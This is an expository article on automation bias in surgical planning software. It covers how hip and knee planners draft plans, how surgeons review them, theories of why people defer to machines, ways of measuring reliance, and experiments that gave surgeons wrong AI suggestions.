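# Automation Bias and Reliance on Software in Surgical Planning

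## How software drafts a surgical plan and where the surgeon checks it

Surgical planning means deciding, before an operation, what to cut, what to implant and where to put it. In joint replacement, the traditional method is templating, in which the surgeon lays outlines of the available implants over the patient's images and picks the size and position that fit. Templating on plain radiographs, with acetate sheets or on a screen, is called 2D planning. Glinkowski, Spalińska and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, treat it as the conventional method that newer ones compete with. 3D planning uses a three-dimensional model of the bones, usually built from a CT scan. In AI-assisted planning, a trained model outlines the anatomy, finds landmarks, or proposes the implant and its position.

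Preparing a 3D plan by hand takes hours. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Preoperative Planning System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that preparing hip scans took people about 185 minutes a case and their software under two minutes. (Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.) Saving that much time makes 3D planning practical for routine cases, and the resulting plans predict implant sizes better than 2D templates do, according to the 2026 meta-analysis *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*. With such software, surgeons who used to draw plans now often have to judge a finished draft instead.

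### One hip replacement, from scan to theatre

In a total hip replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ball at the top of the thigh bone (femur) and fits a cup into the socket of the pelvis (acetabulum). The new ball sits on a stem set into the hollow shaft of the femur. The plan must set the size of each part, where the saw cuts the neck of the femur, and the cup's inclination and anteversion. Inclination is how steeply the cup opens to the side, and anteversion is how far it faces forward. *Artificial intelligence-driven preoperative CT 3D planning* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) lists dislocation, impingement, loosening and faster wear among the consequences of a badly sized or badly angled cup.

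The process starts with a CT scan. Chen and colleagues took slices a millimetre apart, from the top of the pelvis to 15 cm below the lesser trochanter, a bony knob on the inner side of the upper femur. The software then segments the scan by labelling each point as femur, pelvis or neither, and builds a model from the labelled slices. Chen's team trained their network to do this on scans that engineers and three surgeons had outlined by hand.

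Developers commonly score segmentation with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Identical outlines score 1, and Chen and colleagues reached 0.973. Because the score averages over a whole bone, it can miss a local error. Formus Hip, a planner from New Zealand that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in March 2023, scored 0.95 on the pelvis, but the largest gap at the socket between its surface and the radiologists' averaged 3 mm, according to the clearance file that Innolitics republishes. Cup sizes commonly increase in 2 mm steps, so a gap that large matters if it falls on the rim.

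Segmentation is most likely to fail in unusual patients. According to Wang and colleagues, osteoporosis weakens the contrast between bone and its surroundings, a metal implant in the other hip causes streaks in the image, and tumours or fractures alter the bone's shape. A surgeon can catch the resulting errors by scrolling through the CT slices with the outline drawn on top. The rendered 3D bone is less reliable for this check because it can look just as smooth when the outline is wrong. Products differ in how firmly they direct the surgeon to this check. Innolitics' *Advanced MyHip Planner* describes a planner whose user must verify the automatic segmentation, whereas Formus Hip generates its model without user input and lets the surgeon adjust the plan afterwards.

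The next step is to mark the landmarks, which usually include the two bony points at the front of the pelvis (the anterior superior iliac spines), the joint where the pubic bones meet, the centre of the femoral head and the lesser trochanter. The pelvic points define a reference plane, which the software uses to turn the pelvis to a neutral position before it measures anything, so an error in that plane affects every cup angle in the plan. Small errors do little harm. For example, if the two front points lie 24 cm apart, marking one of them 5 mm too high tilts the reference frame by about 1.2 degrees. A badly misplaced point does more harm, but the surgeon can see it if the program shows its markers on the bone.

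Other problems at this step are harder to see. Specialists have not agreed on one standard for the pelvic plane, as Wang and colleagues point out, and finding the centre of rotation in a deformed socket still depends on experience, so there may be no agreed right answer for the software to match. The pelvis also tilts differently when the patient lies down for the scan than when they stand. In Wang and colleagues' example, a cup planned at 20 degrees of anteversion on the lying scan has only about 10 degrees once the patient stands. The lying CT cannot show this change, so the surgeon needs images in other postures. Some software uses these images. According to the device description at Innolitics, RI.HIP MODELER recommends a baseline cup angle based on how the patient's pelvis and spine move, and reminds the surgeon to verify and adjust it.

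Programs differ most in how the implant is chosen. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the software supplied measured, straightened bones, and two orthopaedic residents placed the cup and then the stem themselves, in about eight minutes a case. As they worked, the program displayed the bone coverage of the cup, the predicted leg length and the offset (the sideways distance between the centre of the hip and the shaft of the femur), with the other hip for comparison. Other software makes the first choice itself. *Value of 3D preoperative planning for primary total hip arthroplasty* (Huo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic search that matches an implant to the patient's bones. The system in *Advantages and effectiveness of AI three-dimensional reconstruction technology in the preoperative planning* (2025) sets the cup's position, size and angles, matches the stem to the width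 of the marrow canal, and simulates the bone cut so that the legs are equal in length.

The software's proposed plan depends on a target that may not suit the patient. Wang and colleagues trace the common target of 40 degrees of inclination and 20 of anteversion to a "safe zone" based on historical data. That zone makes little allowance for how an individual's spine and pelvis move. The surgeon can see the implant in place on screen with its measurements, but it is usually harder to find out how close the software came to choosing another size, or whether this hip resembles those in the training data. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, mapped 172 studies of AI in joint replacement and could confirm in only five that the researchers had addressed uncertainty or cases unlike the training data.

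Some problems are easy to see in the plan. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman with a hip destroyed by an old infection. The plan called for the smallest stem in the range, but on screen even that stuck out beyond the bone. The surgical team prepared to cut and reshape the femur, did so, and implanted the planned sizes.

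The surgeon then opens the default plan, which is the version that the software or the manufacturer's engineer presents before the surgeon edits it. The surgeon can change a size, move a component or redo an outline, and then approves the result. The modification rate is the share of default plans that the surgeon changes before approval. In a study by Lu and colleagues, one senior surgeon reviewed plans for 95 difficult hips, generated by a program named AIJOINT, and accepted all of them unchanged, a modification rate of zero. Each plan gave cup size and target angles, the planned hip centre, leg-length and offset targets, and stem size and alignment.

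Regulators rely heavily on the surgeon's review of the plan. FDA cleared AIJOINT in August 2024 for use by trained physicians, on the condition that its output "cannot be used as a basis for clinical diagnosis and treatment decisions alone". In the maker's tests, which covered only the software, landmarks were within a millimetre of those physicians had marked, and measurements were accurate to 1 mm for lengths and 1 degree for angles. For Formus Hip, at least 80% of recommended sizes had to be within two sizes of the surgeons' answer, and the program easily met that threshold. Neither company submitted a clinical study. The clearances therefore depend on a competent check by the surgeon, without a measure of how often that check catches a bad plan.

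The surgeon makes the last decision in theatre. Many hip implants go in without cement, and Lewis, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Summary*, explain that a tight fit first holds such an implant in place, until bone grows into its roughened surface. The surgeon judges that fit by hand, enlarging the socket step by step until the bone grips. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the surgeon also measured the distances from the lesser trochanter to the bone cut and to the tip of the stem, and checked both against the plan. Errors of execution can still occur at this stage, and on radiographs after surgery these two distances differed from the plan by 4 to 5 mm on average.

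The protocol that Lu and colleagues followed allowed the surgeon to depart from the plan in theatre because of exposure, bone quality, bone defects or soft-tissue tension. The planned and implanted sizes matched exactly for the cup in 59 of the 95 hips and for the stem in 61. So a surgeon who had altered nothing on screen used a different cup size in more than a third of the operations. Some of those changes were responses to things no scan could show, and some may have corrected faults that a closer look at the screen would have caught. The exact-match figures do not distinguish the two. Even an exact match does not prove that the plan was right, because a surgeon who expects a size 50 cup may stop enlarging the socket at 50. Researchers score a plan against a reference standard, which may be the implanted size or the verdict of an expert panel, and the implanted size is partly a product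 of the plan.

### Other software that plans or advises

Knee surgeons have the longest experience with default plans that someone else draws up. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022) describe how the manufacturer builds a model from CT or MRI and applies a fixed set of surgical preferences. The surgeon can then alter 14 settings: the size, three rotations and three shifts of each of the two main components. Across 5,409 plans, 39 surgeons made an average of about seven corrections per plan, counting each half-millimetre, half-degree or size step as one. Many of these corrections reflect the surgeon's preference as much as an error in the plan, since surgeons do not agree on the best alignment for a knee.

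The approved plan often becomes a patient-specific instrument, a cutting or drilling guide made to fit one patient's anatomy, so the decisive check comes earlier, when the surgeon approves the plan. A hip surgeon working from a paper plan can depart from it at any moment, but a knee surgeon with a custom guide has to set the guide aside or recut the bone. In the trial *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* (2026), the surgeon and a team of engineers could review the cuts, the implant and its placement repeatedly before finalising the plan. People may also do most of the drafting. Smith & Nephew's staff produce the bone model and plan that surgeons then view and edit, according to Innolitics' *CORIOGRAPH Pre-Op Planning and Modeling Services* (2024).

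Surgeons can also use navigation and robotic systems to carry out a plan in theatre. A navigation system tracks the instruments and shows the surgeon where they are relative to the plan. A robotic arm can also guide the tool or keep it within planned limits. The hip planner in Innolitics' *NAVIPLAN* computes an initial choice of implant and position, which the surgeon inspects before exporting the plan to a navigation system.

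Outside joint replacement, much planning software builds a model for the surgeon to study. *The digital evolution of surgical planning* (Khubzan, Alharati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of virtual, augmented and mixed reality. The studies included headset models for removing part of a kidney or lung, for liver surgery, for replacing a heart valve through a catheter, and for repairing fractures of the jaw and the upper shin bone. The surgeon views the model from different angles and makes the plan. In some of these studies, the model led surgeons to change their existing plan in 32% to 52% of cases.

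Software can also guide the surgeon during the operation, with overlays that project a model onto the patient or mark structures on the live image. The surgeon has only seconds to question an overlay, much less time than for a plan reviewed the evening before. One hip replacement system works on live X-ray images. Its maker rules out using it when key landmarks cannot be identified, according to Innolitics' *OrthoGrid Hip AI® 4.0*, so the surgeon has to notice when that happens.

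Risk calculators use data such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values to estimate the probability of death, complications or readmission. They produce no image, but their estimates can affect the decision whether to operate at all. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text. Yapıcı finds that in joint replacement they serve mostly as aids to patient education, communication and consent, but a surgeon can also describe a case and ask for an operative strategy. The surgeon then receives a written argument, with no outline on a scan to check it against.

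These tools call for different kinds of trust, depending on whether they display anatomy or recommend an action. A kidney model shows where the artery runs and leaves the surgeon to decide where to clamp, whereas a hip planner might propose a 52 mm cup at 40 degrees. Deference means adopting the software's suggestion over one's own judgement, whether or not that is wise, and in the full sense it requires software that recommends an action. The distinction is not always clear. A risk calculator recommends nothing, yet a predicted mortality of 12% can strongly influence the surgeon's decision, and a 3D model can mislead through what it leaves out. A single hip program can also do both, displaying anatomy while the surgeon inspects the bones and recommending an action once it suggests a cup.

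### How widely surgeons use it

The available figures are indirect because registries tend to count robots, not planning programs. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons runs the main US registry of joint replacements. Its *2025 AJRR Annual Report Webinar* (2026) reported robotic assistance in just over 6% of elective first-time hip replacements in 2024, slightly below the figure in the previous year's report, and in about 16% of first-time total knee replacements. Only about 44% of hip records had the technology fields filled in, so the hip figure is uncertain. In Australia, robot-assisted surgery was the most common form of first-time total knee replacement in 2023, according to *Operative Time Differences in Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2026).

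Counts of robot-assisted operations leave out those planned on software but done with ordinary instruments. They also include operations using systems that map the joint during surgery and need no scan beforehand. The share of operations that begin from a software-drafted plan could therefore be well above or below these percentages.

### Terms for misplaced trust and misplaced doubt

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants, so that the user adopts its errors. When planning a hip replacement, for example, the software might put a pelvic landmark in the wrong place and propose a cup that faces too far forward. The surgeon glances at the 3D view, approves the plan and implants the cup at that angle. Acting on a wrong suggestion is called an error of commission.

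An error of omission occurs when a surgeon misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Suppose a kidney has a small second artery that the segmentation left out. A surgeon who would once have searched the scan for extra vessels studies the model instead, clamps one artery, and discovers the other only when it bleeds. Software that only displays anatomy can cause this error as easily as software that makes recommendations.

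Over-reliance means accepting suggestions that are wrong, not just accepting many suggestions. A surgeon who approved 95 plans out of 95 may have found them all sound, or may have stopped looking closely after the first dozen. The approval record is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs plans with known errors to tell which happened.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting correct suggestions. It gets less attention, though the conditions for it are common. Chen and colleagues found that templating on printed radiographs underestimated the cup by about two sizes on average. A surgeon trained on such templates may think the cup in a correct 3D proposal is too big and choose a smaller one.

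## Why people accept a machine's suggestion, and when they should

A surgeon who approves a faulty plan may not have checked it, may have checked it and missed the fault, or may have seen the fault and sided with the software anyway. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have several explanations, each of which fits some of these cases better than others. Most of their experiments used pilots or students at simulated control panels rather than surgeons reviewing plans, so applying the explanations to surgery requires inference.

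### Four explanations

In the 1990s, while studying automated cockpits, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people use a machine's suggestion as a mental shortcut, because a suggestion that is usually right saves them the effort of searching for evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier's group in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulator to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

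Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges and map were always right. Those with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. But on average they missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.2 of the same events, and they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

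These results don't show whether people fail to check the gauges or check them and discount the readings. Skitka then gave other students written scenarios in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and stated how reliable each was. The students showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice mainly because they do not look for other evidence. However, the scenarios gave students the gauge readings, so the result is only weak evidence of how people treat information they have to find themselves.

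If the shortcut explanation is right, surgeons will miss errors in a default plan when the view that reveals them takes effort to open. For example, a surgeon might look only at the rendered bone, never scroll through the CT slices, and miss a segmentation that cuts off part of the socket's rim. The surgeon would probably catch the error if the program displayed the slice that shows it beside the implant.

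Another explanation is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how complacency could grow. Each correct suggestion raises the user's trust, so the user checks a little less, and the habit strengthens because nothing goes wrong. A failure that the user notices has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Better software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Lyell and colleagues (2017) point out in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias.

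If this explanation is right, a surgeon would check the first plan from a new program carefully and the two-hundredth much less carefully, and would be most likely to miss an error when other work was waiting. If the cause is instead a mental shortcut, it could mislead a surgeon even on the first plan.

Attention can also fail while the user appears to be checking. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had not finished checking, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, whereas those who missed it did not slow down. The researchers call this looking but not seeing. If surgeons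 do the same, a log of someone scrolling through every CT slice is weak evidence that the check worked.

The evidence is mixed on whether software that recommends an action is riskier than software that only displays information. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment on ice forming on aircraft, in which wrong information hurt pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended a response. In their own experiment, students were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whether the aid only named the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out.

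Anchoring can distort people's judgement even when they are paying attention. It means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, often a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did.

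An anchored surgeon would correct a plan, but not by enough. Suppose the default plan puts the cup at 25 degrees of anteversion and the surgeon, working alone, would have chosen 15. The surgeon notices that the cup faces too far forward, moves it to 20 and feels that the problem is solved. This plan counts as changed in the modification rate, even though the software has shifted the surgeon's choice by 5 degrees. A surgeon who settles on 15 degrees before opening the plan may instead anchor on that number and keep it even when the software is right.

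The remaining explanation is that people hand over responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Responsibility for a surgical plan is also often divided between the engineer who drafts it and the surgeon who approves it, and each may assume that the other has checked the landmarks.

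People may also defer because disagreeing is risky for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their professional risk. The researchers do not count this as automation bias, since someone can see that the advice is poor and follow it anyway. A surgeon might similarly approve a questionable plan because a bad result would be harder to defend after overruling the software, and a clearer display of the anatomy would not prevent that.

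There is some evidence that people defer to machines even without such pressure. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which players read a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. The researchers call it strong automation bias when people follow the machine after considering contrary evidence, and weak automation bias when they follow it without consulting that evidence.

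An experiment could separate these explanations by giving surgeons a plan with a misplaced pelvic landmark, recording what they open and change, and asking afterwards what they noticed. A surgeon taking a shortcut would not open the view that shows the landmark. One whose attention had lapsed would open it but be unable to say where the landmark was. A surgeon anchored to the plan would adjust the cup too little, and one who had handed responsibility to the software might describe the error accurately but still approve the plan.

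### When accepting is the right decision

Accepting a suggestion is often sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues, who find strong automation bias morally troubling, grant that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot easily verify. When a surgeon disagrees with the software's plan, and wrongly accepting it would do about as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the surgeon should accept the plan if the software is more likely to be right. That judgment should take into account everything the surgeon can see, including the quality of the scan, the software's record in similar patients and anything unusual about the current patient.

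Suppose 100 hips each need one of two stems, standard or high-offset, and a later review establishes which was right. The software picks the right stem in 80 cases and the surgeon, working alone, in 60. Their errors are independent, so the surgeon is right 60% of the time whether or not the software is. Both are then right in 48 cases, only the software is right in 32, only the surgeon is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8.

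Out of 100 hips, a surgeon who always defers to the software gets 80 right, and one who never defers gets 60. A surgeon who could tell which choice was right in every disagreement would get 92. That surgeon would still get the other 8 wrong, because the software suggests the same wrong stem the surgeon chose and there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

No surgeon can perfectly tell good suggestions from bad ones, and moderate skill at this helps surprisingly little. The surgeon and the software disagree in 44 cases, and the software is right in 32 of them, or 73%. With nothing else to go on, the surgeon should therefore accept every suggestion, even though 12 will be wrong. Being selective is better only if the surgeon settles more than 32 of the 44 disagreements correctly. Suppose the surgeon settles three-quarters of them correctly, accepting 24 of the 32 good suggestions and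 rejecting 9 of the 12 bad ones. The surgeon then gets 81 hips right in total, only one more than by always deferring. A surgeon can therefore use the software well and still sometimes give up a correct view, as happens three times here.

Knowing where the software fails helps more. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients have a metal implant in the other hip, which streaks the scan, and that the software is right in only 8 of those 20 but in 72 of the other 80. The surgeon is right 60% of the time in both groups. A surgeon who defers to the software on clean scans and relies on their own judgement on streaked ones will be right in 72 plus 12, or 84, cases, without any special insight into individual cases. Surgeons can do this only if developers test their software on difficult scans and publish the results, but few of the studies that Yapıcı mapped even addressed cases unlike the training data.

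The figure of 92 also depends on the surgeon having a separate opinion. Suppose the surgeon sees the software's choice first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The surgeon's own view is now right in 70 cases instead of 60, because the software is right more often when they disagree. But in 6 of the 12 cases where only the surgeon would have been right, the surgeon now shares the software's error, so even perfect discrimination yields only 86. If the surgeon always adopts the software's view, the maximum falls to 80 and the review adds nothing. A researcher who measured only the surgeon's accuracy would see it improve in both scenarios.

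The surgeon's and the software's errors can be correlated even when the surgeon plans first. A badly deformed hip is hard for both, and a CT taken with the patient lying down can mislead both about pelvic tilt. The real maximum is therefore probably lower than a calculation from the two accuracy rates suggests.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recommends a similar order for diagnosis. Under what Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, clinicians first work out their own possible diagnoses, then weigh the software's answer alongside the other evidence and look into any conflict between the two. Sánchez has not tested this concept, but the stem example shows why the order could matter. The order is harder to follow when planning software opens with a finished plan.

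### How researchers measure reliance

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that records, for each case, whether the person's first judgement, the advice and the final decision were each right. For a choice between two options, this gives eight possible patterns. The table below applies them to the invented surgeon who settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly.

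| First judgement | Software | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | Both agreed and were right |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | The surgeon abandoned a correct shared answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | The surgeon rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | The software corrected the surgeon |
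| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | The surgeon rejected correct advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | The surgeon escaped a shared error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Both made the same mistake |

The simplest measures are two acceptance rates:

Acceptance rate of wrong advice = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions given

Acceptance rate of right advice = right suggestions accepted ÷ right suggestions given

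A hypothetical surgeon accepts 11 of 20 wrong suggestions (55%) and 72 of 80 right ones (90%). The 35-percentage-point gap between these rates measures how well the surgeon tells good advice from bad. A surgeon who accepts every suggestion has a gap of zero, as does, on average, one who accepts half at random.

The gap also depends on how readily a person accepts advice in general. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates that readiness from the ability to discriminate. Its measure of sensitivity is:

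d′ = z(acceptance rate of right advice) − z(acceptance rate of wrong advice)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A trusting surgeon who accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.1, and so does a sceptical one who accepts 65% of right advice and 23% of wrong advice. On this measure they discriminate equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require before accepting, although the gap between the two rates is 25 points for the trusting surgeon and 42 for the sceptic. Researchers cannot calculate d′ when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so they adjust such rates slightly first. This happens easily if a study includes only a few wrong suggestions.

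Acceptance rates do not reveal whether the advice changed anyone's mind. For that, researchers need the first judgement:

Share of correct judgements overturned = correct first judgements changed to match wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong

For the hypothetical surgeon, this is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The corresponding benefit, the share of wrong first judgements that right advice corrected, is 24 out of 32, or 75%.

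In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but many included little analysis of the new errors it could introduce. Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting the correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the rate in the review's healthcare studies was 6% to 11%. Those studies mostly involved yes-or-no decisions without images, such as whether to prescribe a drug, so the range may not apply to surgical planning.

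Such percentages also depend on what researchers divide by. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 67 they dropped their own earlier answer for a conflicting one from the AI. This helped in 29 cases and did harm in 38. The researchers divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report a bias rate of 7%. Calculated the same way, the invented surgeon's rate is 3%, not 25%. A person can therefore have a low bias rate by this measure and still have a strong tendency to give way when the advice is wrong.

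Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 harmful reversals as strong automation bias. They consider the objection that an expert who lacked confidence might have deferred rationally, but reply that the test is whether the system deserved the trust, however confident the user felt. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system handles irregular incomes badly but follows it for an applicant with an irregular income. That would be a mistake, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system. A harmful reversal alone is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a surgeon who sensibly deferred to the better judge in the stem example would still abandon 12 correct views.

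Many planning decisions are numbers, such as a cup angle, and a surgeon can move part of the way towards the software's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A surgeon who starts at 15 degrees, sees a suggestion of 25 and settles on 20 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It falls below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if they move past it. Some researchers clip such results to 0 or 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true size of the effect.

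A person can give advice a high weight without being biased. If the advice is independent and about as accurate as the person's own estimate, a weight of 0.5 is reasonable. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, but general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. The best weight rises with the accuracy of the advice. If the surgeon's typical error is twice as large as the software's, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, the surgeon should give the software's number a weight of 0.8, and moving only halfway toward it would be under-reliance.

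### Why the comparison needs an unaided baseline

The invented surgeon accepted 11 of 20 wrong suggestions, or 55%. Without the software, the surgeon would have chosen the same wrong stem in 8 of those 11 cases, or 40% of the 20, so the software added 15 percentage points. An acceptance rate combines errors that the advice caused with errors that people would have made anyway, so only the excess over the unaided rate indicates bias.

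Campagner and colleagues argue that several common measures of reliance show only agreement, because they leave out the person's first judgement, which may have matched the advice already. They applied their framework to four sets of diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians, in which agreement with the AI reached 81%. In the MRI study, the odds of keeping a wrong first judgement when the AI was right were about seven times the odds of accepting the correction. Those clinicians relied on the software too little, which an agreement rate alone would not have shown.

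Researchers can get a baseline from a separate group that works without the software. In the engine-fire experiment, a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 75% of those using the automated one, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Skitka's experiment had a baseline for missed events but none for wrong instructions, because students without the aid received no instructions to follow. A control group shows the average effect of the software, but not which individuals changed their minds.

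Recording each person's own judgement first shows this, but the timing creates problems. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the two rounds to make the experts less likely to remember their earlier answers. However, people rarely give identical estimates twice, so some of the 38 harmful reversals may have been ordinary variation that happened to match the AI. Asking for both judgements in one sitting reduces that variation, but a surgeon who has just drawn up a plan has an independent opinion and may be attached to it. Such an experiment may therefore find less automation bias than the same surgeons would show at work, where the default plan is on screen from the start.

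## Experiments that gave surgeons wrong or imperfect advice

Few researchers have deliberately shown surgeons wrong advice from software and counted how many followed it. In the most direct experiment, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues tested surgeons on where to cut during an operation. Other researchers have given surgeons real software that was sometimes wrong, or asked them to judge text from a language model. Only one of these studies, on lung surgery, involved planning.

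### Wrong incision lines in gallbladder removal

A surgeon removing a gallbladder has to cut close to its wall and stay clear of the bile duct. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, cite a bile duct injury rate of 1.5%, and some of these injuries need complex repairs. In the experiment by Morais and colleagues, 19 surgeons judged still frames from robot-assisted gallbladder removals, on which an overlay suggested an incision. No trained model produced these overlays, so the researchers could decide which ones would be wrong.

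According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones, and 65.4% of their decisions were right. Those percentages fit a total of 231 decisions:

| Overlay | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| All | 166 | 65 | 231 |

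If 19 surgeons had judged each of the 20 frames once, they would have made 380 decisions. Either each surgeon saw overlays on only some frames, or the rates leave out part of the experiment.

The gap between the two acceptance rates is 16.3 percentage points, and the sensitivity, d′, is about 0.47. A surgeon with that sensitivity who saw a correct and a wrong overlay side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are uncertain. If the 231 decisions were independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 29 points. But the same surgeons judged the same frames, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

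The surgeons also rejected 65 overlays, 37 of which were correct. A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right in 160 of the 231 cases (69%), slightly more often than these surgeons were. This doesn't justify accepting every overlay during surgery, because a wrong cut can injure the duct, while rejecting a correct line may only mean taking another look.

Both accuracy figures depend on the share of overlays that were wrong, which was almost a third. If a real system were wrong 5% of the time and surgeons accepted correct and wrong overlays at the same rates as in the experiment, they would reject about 22 correct overlays and 2 wrong ones out of every 100, and accept 3 wrong ones. They might catch even fewer of the wrong ones if a reliable system makes them check less, as Manzey and colleagues propose.

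The 60.6% may overstate the surgeons' automation bias, because on hard frames they might have chosen the same wrong incision without the overlay. The acceptance rates alone can't separate bias from difficulty, but the researchers could do so if the surgeons marked their own incision in one of the experiment's two phases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* included such a baseline. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they could see its suggestion and 40.4% when they could not, so most of the agreement that looked like over-reliance also occurred without advice. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

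STITCHES concludes that human review is not a reliable safety net. For this task, that holds whatever the cause, because the surgeons let most of the wrong overlays through. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the overlays swayed surgeons who would otherwise have cut in the right place, asking them to commit to a cutting line before seeing the overlay might help. If the frames were too hard to judge, the surgeons would need a better view or more training.

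Because the overlay and the anatomy were in the same picture, the shortcut of not looking elsewhere cannot explain much. The surgeons may have looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or anchored on the suggested line. A still frame also lacks information that surgeons normally use, such as how tissue moves when they pull on it, so wrong lines would be harder to spot than in a real operation.

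### Ear specialists who gave their own answer first

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides a cleaner measure of how often clinicians changed their minds, using a diagnostic task in a surgical specialty. Otology professors and residents diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these cases (79.2%) and were right in 95.9% of those. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 31.7% of cases.

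On balance the advice helped greatly, since the clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Deference to bad advice can explain at most 13 of those 46 changes, because in the other 33 the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis.

The figure of 13 out of 1,300, or 1%, is low partly because the AI rarely disagreed with a clinician who was right. According to the reported counts, this happened in only 32 to 46 cases, and the clinicians ended up wrong in 28% to 41% of them. They gained a great deal from an accurate system but still gave up correct diagnoses fairly easily when it disagreed. The low bias rate among Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists needs the same caution.

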